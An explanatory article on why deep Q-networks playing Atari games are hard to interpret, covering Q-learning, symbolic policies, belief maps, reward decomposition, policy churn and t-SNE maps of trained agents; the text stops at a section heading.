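# Why deep Q-networks are hard to interpret, and how symbolic game strategies differ

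## How a Q-network plays and what a symbolic strategy is

A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns to play a game by estimating how much reward each available action will bring. It is trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward instead of examples of correct play. Q-networks drew wide attention in 2015, when DeepMind trained them on dozens of Atari 2600 games using only the picture on the screen and the score. On many of those games, the networks matched or beat a human tester. A Q-network's strategy is the combined effect of about 1.7 million numbers and isn't written out anywhere, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it.

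Other researchers build agents that choose actions by explicit rules, decision trees, formulas or short programs. A person can read these, at least in principle. Many of these agents still depend on a neural network to find the objects on the screen, and some play worse.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

The learning program is called the *agent*. At each step it observes a *state* of the game, picks an *action*, such as pushing the joystick left, and receives a *reward*, which in Atari games is the change in the score. A *policy* is the rule, written down or implicit, that maps each state to an action. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) defines the agent's goal as learning the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time.

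Most methods give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a *discount* factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a common setting for Atari, a reward 100 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37.

A *Q-value* is the total discounted reward an agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate Q-values has no need to plan ahead. It compares the Q-values of the actions open to it and takes the *greedy action*, the one with the highest. Q-learning is a way of getting those values from experience. It starts with arbitrary numbers and corrects one of them after every step:

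Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward and s′ the state that follows. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α scales each correction.

Suppose an agent in a paddle-and-ball game gives the action "right" a Q-value of 2.0. It moves right, the ball breaks a brick, and the agent receives a reward of 1. In the new state, its highest Q-value is 3.0. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. The old estimate was 1.7 below the target, so the update adds a tenth of that difference and the Q-value becomes 2.17. The reward is the only observed value in this calculation, because the 3.0 is also an estimate. Over many games, the effect of each reward spreads back to the moves that led to it.

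### The deep Q-network

A table with one entry per state and action is enough for a very small game. Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with a neural network that estimates the Q-values from the state. This first agent learned seven games. The better-known version, published in Nature in 2015 as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, has the same design with a larger network.

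The console draws a picture of 210 by 160 pixels 60 times a second. Before the pictures reach the network, software turns each one grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, and then stacks the last four that the agent has seen, which are its entire memory. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the stack is needed because a single picture does not show which way the ball is moving.

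From there the numbers pass through five layers. The first three are *convolutional*: each slides small grids of weights across the picture and computes how strongly each patch matches each grid. The fourth combines all of the results, and the last produces one Q-value per action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the whole network as about twenty lines of code, and the layer sizes given there yield these counts for a game with 18 actions:

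| Layer | Size | Adjustable numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution 1 | 32 grids of 8 × 8, over 4 frames | 8,224 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 grids of 4 × 4 | 32,832 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 grids of 3 × 3 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 3,136 values to 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | 512 values to 18 Q-values | 9,234 |
| Total | | 1,693,362 |

*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) gives the same total for DQN on the submarine game Seaquest. Some earlier designs took the action as an additional input, so they needed a separate pass through the network for each action. DQN has one output per action, so a single pass computes every Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the largest one.

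Training applies the Q-learning update, but there is no table entry to overwrite, so the algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to shrink the error. An update for one screen therefore changes the Q-values of other screens too. This helps the network handle screens that were not in its training, but it can also make training go wrong. DQN has two safeguards against this. The first is a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps (the most recent million, in the 2013 version) from which training draws small random batches. Without it, the network would learn from long runs of nearly identical frames, and an agent that currently preferred to go left would see mostly the left side of the screen. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay. The second is a *target network*, a copy of the network that supplies the Q-values for the next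 state and changes less often, so that the target does not shift with every update. Training can also work without either safeguard. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) builds on PQN, a newer variant that instead runs many games in parallel and uses normalisation.

An agent that always took the greedy action would never learn how good the alternatives are. Mnih and colleagues therefore made their agent choose some actions at random during training. The share of random actions fell from all of them at the start to one in ten after a million frames. They also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings would work across games with very different scoring. A DQN's Q-values are therefore not measured in game points. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks,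 a brick from the valuable top rows counts the same as one from the bottom.

Several agents in later sections were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. PPO trains a network to output a probability for each action and raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. Its clipped objective removes the incentive to change the policy much in one update. A PPO agent has no Q-values to inspect, but it usually has a learned estimate of how much reward to expect from each state, rather than for each action.

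### Frames, decisions and scores

DQN chooses an action, and the emulator repeats it, usually for four frames. At 60 frames a second, that makes 15 decisions a second. Mnih and colleagues used three frames in Space Invaders, because with four the blinking lasers became invisible to the agent. The standard training run of 200 million frames is 50 million decisions, or about 38 days of continuous game time. According to Sorokin and colleagues, training a DQN takes 12 to 14 days of computing time on one graphics processor.

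Papers measure an agent's experience in different units. *Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes "game frames", which the emulator produces, from "training frames", which the agent sees and acts on. There are usually four times as many game frames as training frames. Machado and colleagues recommend including skipped frames in the count. Other work counts steps, meaning decisions, so the 100,000 steps of a popular benchmark for fast learners are 400,000 game frames, or just under two hours of play. These units matter for *sample efficiency*, which is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level. DQN and some of its successors are now outdated on that measure. Agent57, a later DeepMind system, needed 78 billion frames (about 41 years of play) to pass the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, while the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) needed 390 million (about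 75 days).

Raw scores do not compare across games, so most papers report a *human-normalised score*:

100 × (agent's score − random play) / (human's score − random play)

On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0% and the human tester 100%. DQN's 2013 results varied widely between games. In Breakout, random play scored 1.2, the human 31 and DQN 168, which puts DQN at 560%. In Seaquest, random play scored 110, the human 28,010 and DQN 1,705, which puts DQN below 6%. The human was an expert player who had spent about two hours on each game. The best human players can do better, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for adding measures based on human world records.

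A score also gives little information about how the agent earned it. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would call the goal. The original emulator was also fully deterministic, so an agent could do well by memorising one good sequence of button presses.

### The weights and the strategy

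A Q-network's strategy is in the values of its weights. Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture and settings for all seven games, so the weights must account for the difference between a network that plays Breakout and one that plays Pong. A weight in the first layer multiplies the brightness of one pixel within an 8-by-8 patch, in one of the four frames, and the network reuses it at 400 positions on the screen. Nothing marks that weight as related to a ball. About 95% of the weights are in the fourth layer, where each links one unnamed intermediate value to another. A full printout of the weights would contain everything that determines the agent's play, but no description of how it plays. The weights may still have structure, but researchers have had to search for it, with mixed success.

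A strategy for a paddle-and-ball game makes the contrast concrete. Here is an invented row of Q-values for one screen, with the ball above and to the right of the paddle:

| Stay | Fire | Right | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

And here is a rule that picks the same action on that screen:

```
if ball.x > paddle.x + 2:    move right
elif ball.x < paddle.x - 2:  move left
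else:                        stay
```

The row shows that the agent will move right, that it rates staying put as the next best choice, and that it expects the difference to be small. The row doesn't show why, and each number combines everything that might happen later into a single total. The next section discusses the information this loses. The row also applies only to this screen. To find out what the agent would do with the ball on the left, someone has to run the network on a screen like that, and each further question about another screen requires another run.

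The rule covers every position of the ball. None of its conditions involve the bricks, so removing a brick cannot change the move. A reader can also find a fault in the rule without watching a game. It doesn't use the ball's direction, so the paddle moves toward the ball's current position and may arrive late for a fast diagonal shot. Correcting that means editing a line or two. Unlike the Q-values, the rule doesn't estimate how much better right is than left or how many points are coming.

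The rule is a small *symbolic policy*, which is a policy written as rules, a decision tree, a formula or a program over named quantities. Using a name like "ball.x" requires an *object-centric state*, a description of the screen as a list of objects with properties such as type and position. In a *hybrid* or *neurosymbolic* agent, a neural network typically produces that list. Saulières counts 54 works that learn an interpretable policy directly and 34 that train a readable policy to imitate an opaque one. Training a simpler model to imitate a network in this way is called *distillation*.

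### Three senses of transparency

Researchers who call a policy transparent may mean that a person can read it, that a person can work through it by hand, or that an explanation of it matches what the agent computes. A policy can be transparent in one of these senses but not in another.

*Readability* is close to what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A readable rule about "ball.x" therefore becomes unreadable if that input is replaced with an anonymous "feature 17", however tidy the rule's form. Size also matters, and Emunds and colleagues argue that rules which choose individual joystick moves become too numerous and complex to read.

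For working through a policy by hand, Lipton's term is *simulatability*. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give an example that passes. It is a policy for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. With position p and velocity v, the program computes three scores:

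- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

It then takes the action with the highest score. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so a car that is already rolling right gets a push to the right. Computing these scores takes six multiplications. One decision by the Q-network in the table above takes about 9.4 million, which would take a person 108 days at one per second without stopping.

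Simulatability involves both working out a single action and taking in the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues measure the first by the time a program needs per decision and the second by its size in bytes. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where the tree names an action. A balanced tree of that size needs ten comparisons per decision, but hardly anyone could keep all 1,024 outcomes in mind. Ringer and Tokic therefore insist that an interpretable policy must be compact as well as explicit, and they prune their trees. Lipton goes further and denies that rules, trees or linear models are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a small neural network. Bytes, seconds and leaves measure human understanding only indirectly, and Ringer and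 Tokic concede that only studies with users can show how good their own measure is.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a *faithful* explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. "It moved right because the ball was on the right" is a plausible explanation of almost any good move in Breakout. It could still be false for a Q-network, because the network might be responding to something else on the screen that correlates with the ball's position. Asking people whether an explanation sounds right cannot expose this error, because it only measures plausibility.

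Jacovi and Goldberg would treat a rule's faithfulness as a claim to check, even when the rule directly controls the agent and so seems faithful automatically. Games give two reasons to agree. First, if a network supplies "ball.x" and sometimes locks onto the wrong object, the rule will look correct but misdescribe what the agent is reacting to. Second, a tree distilled from a Q-network is faithful only about its own decisions. It is evidence about the network at most to the extent that the two agree, and even a tree that copied every action could arrive at those actions differently. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be faithful on every input, and they propose asking how faithful it is and for which inputs.

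## What Q-values leave out, in a two-step decision problem

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions, and the game ends after either one. The first action always brings a reward of 5. The second brings 10 half of the time and nothing the other half. Both have a Q-value of 5, because a Q-value is an average over everything that might happen, and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. You can't tell from the two Q-values which action is the gamble, whether they come from a small table or from a network with 1.7 million weights.

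A Q-value also adds up rewards that arrive at different times. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The chest is as many steps away as the last coin. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are:

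- up: 4 × 0.95⁴ = 3.26
- down: 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 3.52

The two Q-values are close, but one represents a single large reward and the other a run of small ones. This difference doesn't affect the agent's play, which depends only on which value is larger. But a person who wants to know what the agent is heading for can't tell from the values alone.

### Two routes to the same reward

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, turned this loss into an impossibility argument. They wanted to explain an action by its intended outcome, meaning the future states that make the agent rate the action highly. Their example is a game of two moves, with no chance and no discounting:

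| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 (start) | a0 | s1 | 0 |
| s0 (start) | a1 | s2 | 0 |
| s1 | a0 | s3 (end) | 2 |
| s1 | a1 | s4 (end) | 1 |
| s2 | a0 | s5 (end) | 1 |
| s2 | a1 | s6 (end) | 2 |

The best moves from s1 and s2 both earn 2, so after training both first actions have a Q-value of 2. The two optimal plans are a0 followed by a0, which ends in s3, and a1 followed by a1, which ends in s6. The value of the starting state is 2 under either plan, so we cannot tell from it which one the agent will follow. Yau and colleagues derive a theorem from this: whenever a problem has several optimal policies, no method applied after training can recover the intended future. They conclude that someone has to collect the information while the agent is learning.

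That conclusion is broader than the proof, which covers only the value of s0. Someone who has the whole Q-table and knows where each action leads can infer more. The Q-values in s1 are 2 and 1, so an agent that starts with a0 will go on to s3. Only the choice between the two tied first actions remains unknown, and that depends on how the program breaks ties. The theorem also assumes that several optimal policies exist. If every state has a single best action, there are no ties to break. Even then, a single Q-value would be ambiguous. In the drone example, 3.52 could be the total for many different sequences of rewards.

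### Running the policy forward

Anyone with a simulator can get around the theorem by letting the agent take its greedy actions and watching where it goes. In the two-move game, one run is enough. For Atari, the emulator already serves as a simulator. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain reinforcement learning agents, takes this approach because it needs no retraining, but acknowledges that many real applications have no simulator.

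In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) argue that when a game involves chance, even the most likely trajectory can leave out a large share of what may happen. They propose learning to predict future events from further experience once the policy is finished. They tested this on a taxi game with a fuel gauge, in which traffic blocks one move in ten. They first trained a policy with Q-learning, then trained separate predictors for the probability of each event, such as a pick-up or a refuelling stop, at each of the coming steps.

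The predictors revealed a threshold in the policy. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi goes straight for the passenger and most likely drops them off at around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it refuels first, and the pick-up and drop-off come after step 18. The game is small enough to compute the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check the predictions. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, but the largest single errors reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected. Predictions that are accurate on average can therefore still mislead someone who asks why the taxi did not take a particular alternative action.

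Given enough access to the game, we can therefore learn about an agent's future after training, but simulation and later learning both recover what the policy will actually do. Yau and colleagues wanted to recover the future that training had built into the Q-values, which can differ from what happens. If the training data was unrepresentative or the learning method was biased, the agent acts on a mistaken expectation. Simulating the game forward shows how the agent plays as a result, but not what it expected.

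### Belief maps

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to keep a second record during training, which they call a *belief map* and write as H. For each state and action, H(s, a) is an array with one entry for every state–action pair in the game. Each entry is the expected number of future visits to that pair, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates a Q-value, a matching update changes the map:

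H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

Here a\* is the greedy action in the next state s′, and 1(s, a) is an array with a 1 at the entry for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. This is the Q-learning update with "one visit to this pair" in place of the reward.

The map is *consistent* with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by the reward for that pair, and adding up the results, gives back the Q-value:

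Q(s, a) = sum over all pairs (x, b) of H(s, a)[x, b] × R(x, b)

Yau and colleagues prove that this holds after every update if H and Q both start at zero. Both sides are then zero at the start, and each update takes the same weighted average on both sides. Multiplying the single new visit by its reward gives the r in the Q-learning update.

In the two-move game, suppose the learning rate α is 0.5 and the agent reaches s3 for the first time. Q(s1, a0) rises from 0 to 1, and in the map H(s1, a0), the entry for (s1, a0) becomes 0.5. Multiplying that entry by the reward of 2 gives 1, so the map agrees with the Q-value even though neither is correct yet. At the end of training, the map for a0 in the starting state has 1s at (s0, a0) and (s1, a0), while the map for a1 has 1s at (s0, a1) and (s2, a1). Both give a Q-value of 2, but the maps show that the two actions lead to different futures.

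Their main demonstration is a simplified game of blackjack with an endless supply of cards, in which the player can only hit (take a card) or stick. The reward has to depend only on the state and action, so they added four end states: bust, won, drew and lost. The agent trained for 500,000 games. When it holds 10 against a dealer's 7, its map for "hit" shows it taking cards until it reaches a high total. The map peaks at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

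Comparing two agents shows what a map can add to simulation. Both hold 7 against a dealer's 5, but one is well trained and the other learned from a small, fixed replay buffer. The second agent sticks too early because it learned from its data to overestimate the risk of going bust after a hit. Its map shows this overestimate. Simulated games would show only the early sticking, because they use freshly drawn cards.

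The maps also showed a practical case of value ambiguity in Taxi, a standard game of picking up and delivering a passenger. In one state, the two best actions had Q-values of 7.71 and 7.08, and their maps showed two different routes that Yau and colleagues judged equally good.

Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries, while a full set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000, or 9 million. Belief maps, like Q-tables, are therefore impractical for Atari. A neural network can estimate the map instead, but then the guarantee no longer holds, because networks start from random weights and the proof requires both records to start at zero. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the researchers had to sort four continuous measurements into 162 bins. Based on the layer sizes they list, the map network has about 4 million weights, compared with about 68,000 for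 the Q-network it was meant to explain. For a DQN playing Taxi, the comparisons between actions were similar to those from the table but noticeably fuzzier. Yau and colleagues warn that a DQN's map could attribute the wrong intention to the agent, and they consider the method best suited to small problems.

### Splitting a Q-value by time

Towers and colleagues' method keeps less information than a belief map, and it works on Atari. Their network replaces each Q-value with a list. Each entry is the discounted reward expected at one future step, except the last, which covers all later steps. The entries add up to the Q-value, so the agent can choose actions as before. For the drone, the list for "down" is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, and the list for "up" is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26. These lists can't be recovered from the Q-values alone.

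They therefore retrained existing DQN agents to produce the lists, using a million steps of stored experience and four million new ones. The retrained agents scored at least as well as the originals, with 399 against 387 in Breakout and 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders. On one Breakout screen, the retrained network predicted a reward about every 15 steps, which fits a game where the ball has to return to the paddle between bricks. Its Q-values were close to the original's, but that doesn't establish that the original's Q-values were based on the same expected rewards.

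### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

Another option is to split the total by what the reward is for. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use the example of a racing agent that swerves. It may be heading for the goal or avoiding a crash, and its Q-value mixes the two. Their agent learns a separate Q-function for each type of reward c, and the overall Q-value is the sum:

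Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Qc(s, a) ← Qc(s, a) + α [ rc + γ Qc(s′, a\*) − Qc(s, a) ]

Because a\* is the best action for the *sum*, all the components describe the same future play. For agents that use tables, Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each component converges to the correct value.

An earlier method, HRA (hybrid reward architecture), calculated each component's value as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that component, and the results could be badly misleading. In one test game, a grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, the HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. The "gold" value for moving right included gold the agent could still collect afterwards, and the "treasure" value included the treasure. The agent added the two values even though they were based on different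 later actions. Going up would have ended the game with only the treasure, so the agent rated it lower.

To explain a choice between two actions, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's components from the other's. When there are many types of reward, they report only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If the differences are +6, +3, +1 and −5, the +6 is enough. They applied this to Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Its reward includes penalties for crashing and using fuel, a bonus for landing, and "shaping" rewards that designers add as hints about speed, tilt and distance. Near the landing pad, where they expected the risk of a crash to matter most, the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined the choice. The split also exposed an error that the overall Q-value would probably have hidden. An HRA agent had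 learned large positive values for types of reward that can only be negative. They traced this to the optimiser, whose small early mistakes grew through repeated updates.

Reward types are also useful for analysing human play. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, estimated Q-values for the actions of all 22 players, using data from 95 matches in Japan's J1 League. Each Q-value combines three expected future totals: the value of shots, a measure of possessions that end without a shot outside the attacking third, and time with the ball in the attacking third. The weights are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, which the researchers chose by judgement. An analyst can change a weight and see whether the ranking of actions changes. These invented numbers show how that happens:

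| Movement | Shots | Lost possession | Attacking third | Q with third weight 0.2 | Q with third weight 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backward-right | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Forward-right | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Ide and colleagues found such a reversal in a real match situation. When they raised the third weight from 0.2 to 1.0, the best movement for one player changed from backward-right to forward-right. However, the three totals describe what followed when teams played as they did in the data. A team that cared more about the attacking third would also play differently later, which would change the totals. Ide and colleagues therefore describe reweighting as a sensitivity analysis of fixed estimates, not as a new estimate of what each action would be worth under the new priorities.

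Each way of splitting a Q-value separates some futures and leaves others mixed:

| Pair of futures | Belief map | Split by time | Split by reward type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A certain 5, or an even chance of 10 or nothing | Separates them, if the outcomes are different states | Does not: 5 expected at the same step | Does not, if all the points are of one type |
| Four coins, or one chest | Separates them | Separates them | Separates them |
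| The two routes to a reward of 2 | Separates them | Does not: 0, then 2 on both | Only if the designer gives the two rewards different types |

C51, a 2017 relative of DQN, addresses the gamble more directly by learning a probability distribution over the total reward instead of its average. An even chance of 10 or 0 then differs from a certain 5, even though both average 5. C51 was designed to improve scores rather than to provide explanations. All of these methods have to be in place while a network is training, so none can recover the missing information from a finished DQN. Splitting by type also requires a designer to separate the rewards, whereas the usual Atari set-up supplies only changes in a single score.

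### Simple games with complicated Q-functions

Even a complete and exact Q-function may be too complicated to read. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a game with very simple rules whose best policy is extremely intricate. The state s is one number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

- action 0: the next state is 2s, without its whole-number part
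- action 1: the next state is 2s + 2⁻ᴴ, without its whole-number part

Here, H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It is unrelated to the belief map. The agent earns 1 point whenever s is at least one half, and taking action 1 subtracts a small amount from its score. A graph of either action's effect has at most three straight pieces.

The game is easier to follow in binary. Doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, and the agent earns a point whenever the first digit is 1. Action 1 also adds 1 at digit H. For example, if H = 4 and s = 0.375, which is 0.01100 in binary, action 0 leads to 0.1100 and action 1 leads to 0.1101. The added 1 becomes the first digit three steps later and earns a point, which is worth more than the fee. The best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state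 is 0.

As s increases from 0 to 1, that digit flips back and forth, and the best action changes with it. The optimal policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ separate pieces, which is 2,048 for a discount factor of 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 0.99. The optimal Q-function is a fractal, jagged at every scale. Dong and colleagues prove that for a policy made of straight pieces to earn even 92% of the best possible reward, the number of pieces must grow exponentially with H.

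Whether a symbolic policy has a short description depends on which quantities the description may use. The best policy here is a single short rule when written in terms of binary digits, but a decision tree that can only compare s with fixed thresholds would need at least 2,048 leaves when H is 10.

The construction is artificial, so Dong and colleagues also generated random games with at most four straight pieces per action and a horizon of 10 steps. Of 1,000 fully random games, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they used a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% of the games had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. They then trained DQN on one game whose best policy has 765 pieces. Even with 16,384 hidden units and a million games of training, DQN did not get close to the best reward. An agent that learned the game's rules and planned three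 steps ahead before consulting its Q-values did get close.

It is uncertain how often this happens in games people care about. Dong and colleagues show that simple rules do not guarantee a simple Q-function, but their result is not evidence that Breakout or Pong has a fractal one. They also looked for a realistic environment whose optimal Q-function is too complex for a large network to represent, mostly among simulated robot tasks, and did not find one.

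### Greedy actions that flip

A further difficulty is that when a network learns the Q-values, a single update can change the greedy action. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. When the target network was exactly one update behind the main one, they ran both on screens from the replay buffer and counted the screens on which their greedy actions differed.

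Across 15 Atari games, one update changed the greedy action on about 9% of screens for DoubleDQN, a close variant of DQN, and on about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. A full training run has about 10 million updates, so the greedy action in an average state changes roughly a million times. Practitioners expected much slower change. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

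Most of these changes do not seem to be improvements. In Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with every update late in training, when the agent's score had stopped changing. This happens partly because the best and second-best Q-values are often close together. In the invented Breakout row in the previous section, "right" led "stay" by only 0.16, so a small shift could reverse their order. A training method that widens such gaps made the greedy actions change less. Most switches were between actions with different effects, so buttons that do the same thing explain little of the change.

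Schaul and colleagues tested other causes by changing training partway through. Churn stayed high whether they fixed the data or replaced the moving targets with the returns from actual play. It fell sharply when they let only a linear function learn. They concluded that the likely cause is noisy updates combined with a deep network in which every update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that changes in the values and changes in the policy amplify each other.

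Churn can help the agent. DoubleDQN often learned well without deliberate random moves, apparently because its changing preferences already made it try different actions. When it also had to act on a copy of the network that changed only every 120,000 frames, its performance collapsed in most games.

Because of churn, an explanation of a network's choices applies to one saved set of weights. Once training stops, the agent's greedy action on each screen no longer changes. But a copy saved one update earlier might have played differently on a tenth of the screens and scored just as well. Many of those differences are harmless because going up and then left often leads to the same place as going left and then up. An explanation of why the agent went left on a particular screen may therefore describe a preference that one more update would have reversed without affecting how well the agent plays.

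## Looking inside Q-networks trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man

The simplest way to study a trained Q-network is to watch its outputs. Mnih and colleagues plotted their network's predicted value during a stretch of Seaquest and found that the value jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen. This is consistent with the network predicting points for shooting enemies. But a person had to watch the game to connect the jump with the enemy, and the plot doesn't show how the network distinguishes an enemy from anything else.

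*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) was the first detailed attempt to examine the numbers a trained DQN computes just before its Q-values.

### Mapping the last hidden layer

These numbers are the 512 *activations* of the last hidden layer. Zahavy and colleagues trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. As the trained networks played, the researchers saved the 512 activations, the screen and the gradient for each state. The gradient measures how strongly each pixel affects the network's estimate.

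This gave them 120,000 states with 512 numbers each. To plot the states on a flat map, they first reduced the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then reduced the 50 to two with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together. It preserves larger distances much less reliably, so the width of the gap between two clusters on the map means little.

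Each state became a dot, which the researchers could colour by any quantity. Some quantities came straight from the run, such as the estimated value or the time at which the agent reached the state. They extracted others with a program written for each game. For Breakout, these were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether at least one column of the wall was clear. When part of the map took on a single colour, the researchers clicked on dots there to see the screens and described what they had in common. They also drew arrows from each state to the next to find the order in which the agent passed through the clusters.

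### What the maps showed

A good strategy in Breakout is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so the ball gets above the bricks and breaks many of them before coming down. The DQN dug its tunnel on the left. Three clusters contained states with an unfinished tunnel, and they differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was open, and the estimated value rose as the agent cleared the bricks in the way. Zahavy and colleagues call this stage an *option*, the reinforcement learning term for a stretch of behaviour with its own conditions for starting and stopping.

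One cluster came from an emulator bug that lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, as it did states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents how the game unfolds as well as how the screen looks.

The Breakout map also showed that when few bricks were left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern and hit nothing. The gradients showed that the digits of the score affected the network's estimates, which could be another weakness. Clearing the first wall earns 448 points and brings up an identical second wall, with only the score display changed. The best networks of the time scored about 450, so they may have failed to recognise the second wall as the same task. Zahavy and colleagues proposed training an agent without the digits to test this.

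In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The tank refills if a rescued diver is on board, but otherwise the player loses a life. Only a few pixels show whether there is a diver, so two almost identical screens can require opposite actions. Zahavy and colleagues use this example to explain why the best policy is hard to represent. The example follows from the rules of the game, and they did not measure how their network's choice changed with those pixels.

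Their network had learned part of this rule. Its map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver, and the agent avoided surfacing fully without a diver. With one on board, it kept shooting until the oxygen was low, then surfaced for more. But having a diver did not raise the estimated value, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. It never explored the bottom of the screen or collected more than two divers. It scored about 5,000, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The player gets points for an enemy immediately, but for divers only after bringing six to the surface, and clipping every reward to 1 removes most of that bonus.

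In Pac-Man, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a regular order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. Another cluster showed it hiding from the ghosts in the top-left corner. States with a visible bonus box, worth 100 points, had low values, which Zahavy and colleagues attribute to clipping. Clipping also makes a five-point bonus brick count the same as an ordinary one-point brick, so the extra points can't explain the route. The agent may have collected the bonus bricks because they make the ghosts harmless for a while, but the map doesn't show whether that was the reason.

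### How much of the reading came from people

The computer placed the dots, but people decided which features to extract, where one cluster ended and another began, and what to call each one. The final step in the published method is "Analyze manually". Zahavy and colleagues found hand-made features very powerful but acknowledged that they take work to create. People could easily miss a distinction if nobody had thought to extract a feature for it.

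Some of the order in the maps would appear in any Q-network. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, so states with nearly identical activations have nearly identical Q-values, and smooth patches of colour are to be expected on a map of estimated value. Screens that look alike also tend to produce similar activations even in an untrained network, and Zahavy and colleagues report no comparison with one. They would need such a comparison to support their stronger conclusion that grouping states into a hierarchy explains DQN's success.

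The clusters support descriptions of what the agent usually does, such as digging on the left first. But the researchers did not test whether changing the activations changed the behaviour, so the maps can't establish that the network uses the distinctions people found in them.

### Why single neurons are poor units of meaning

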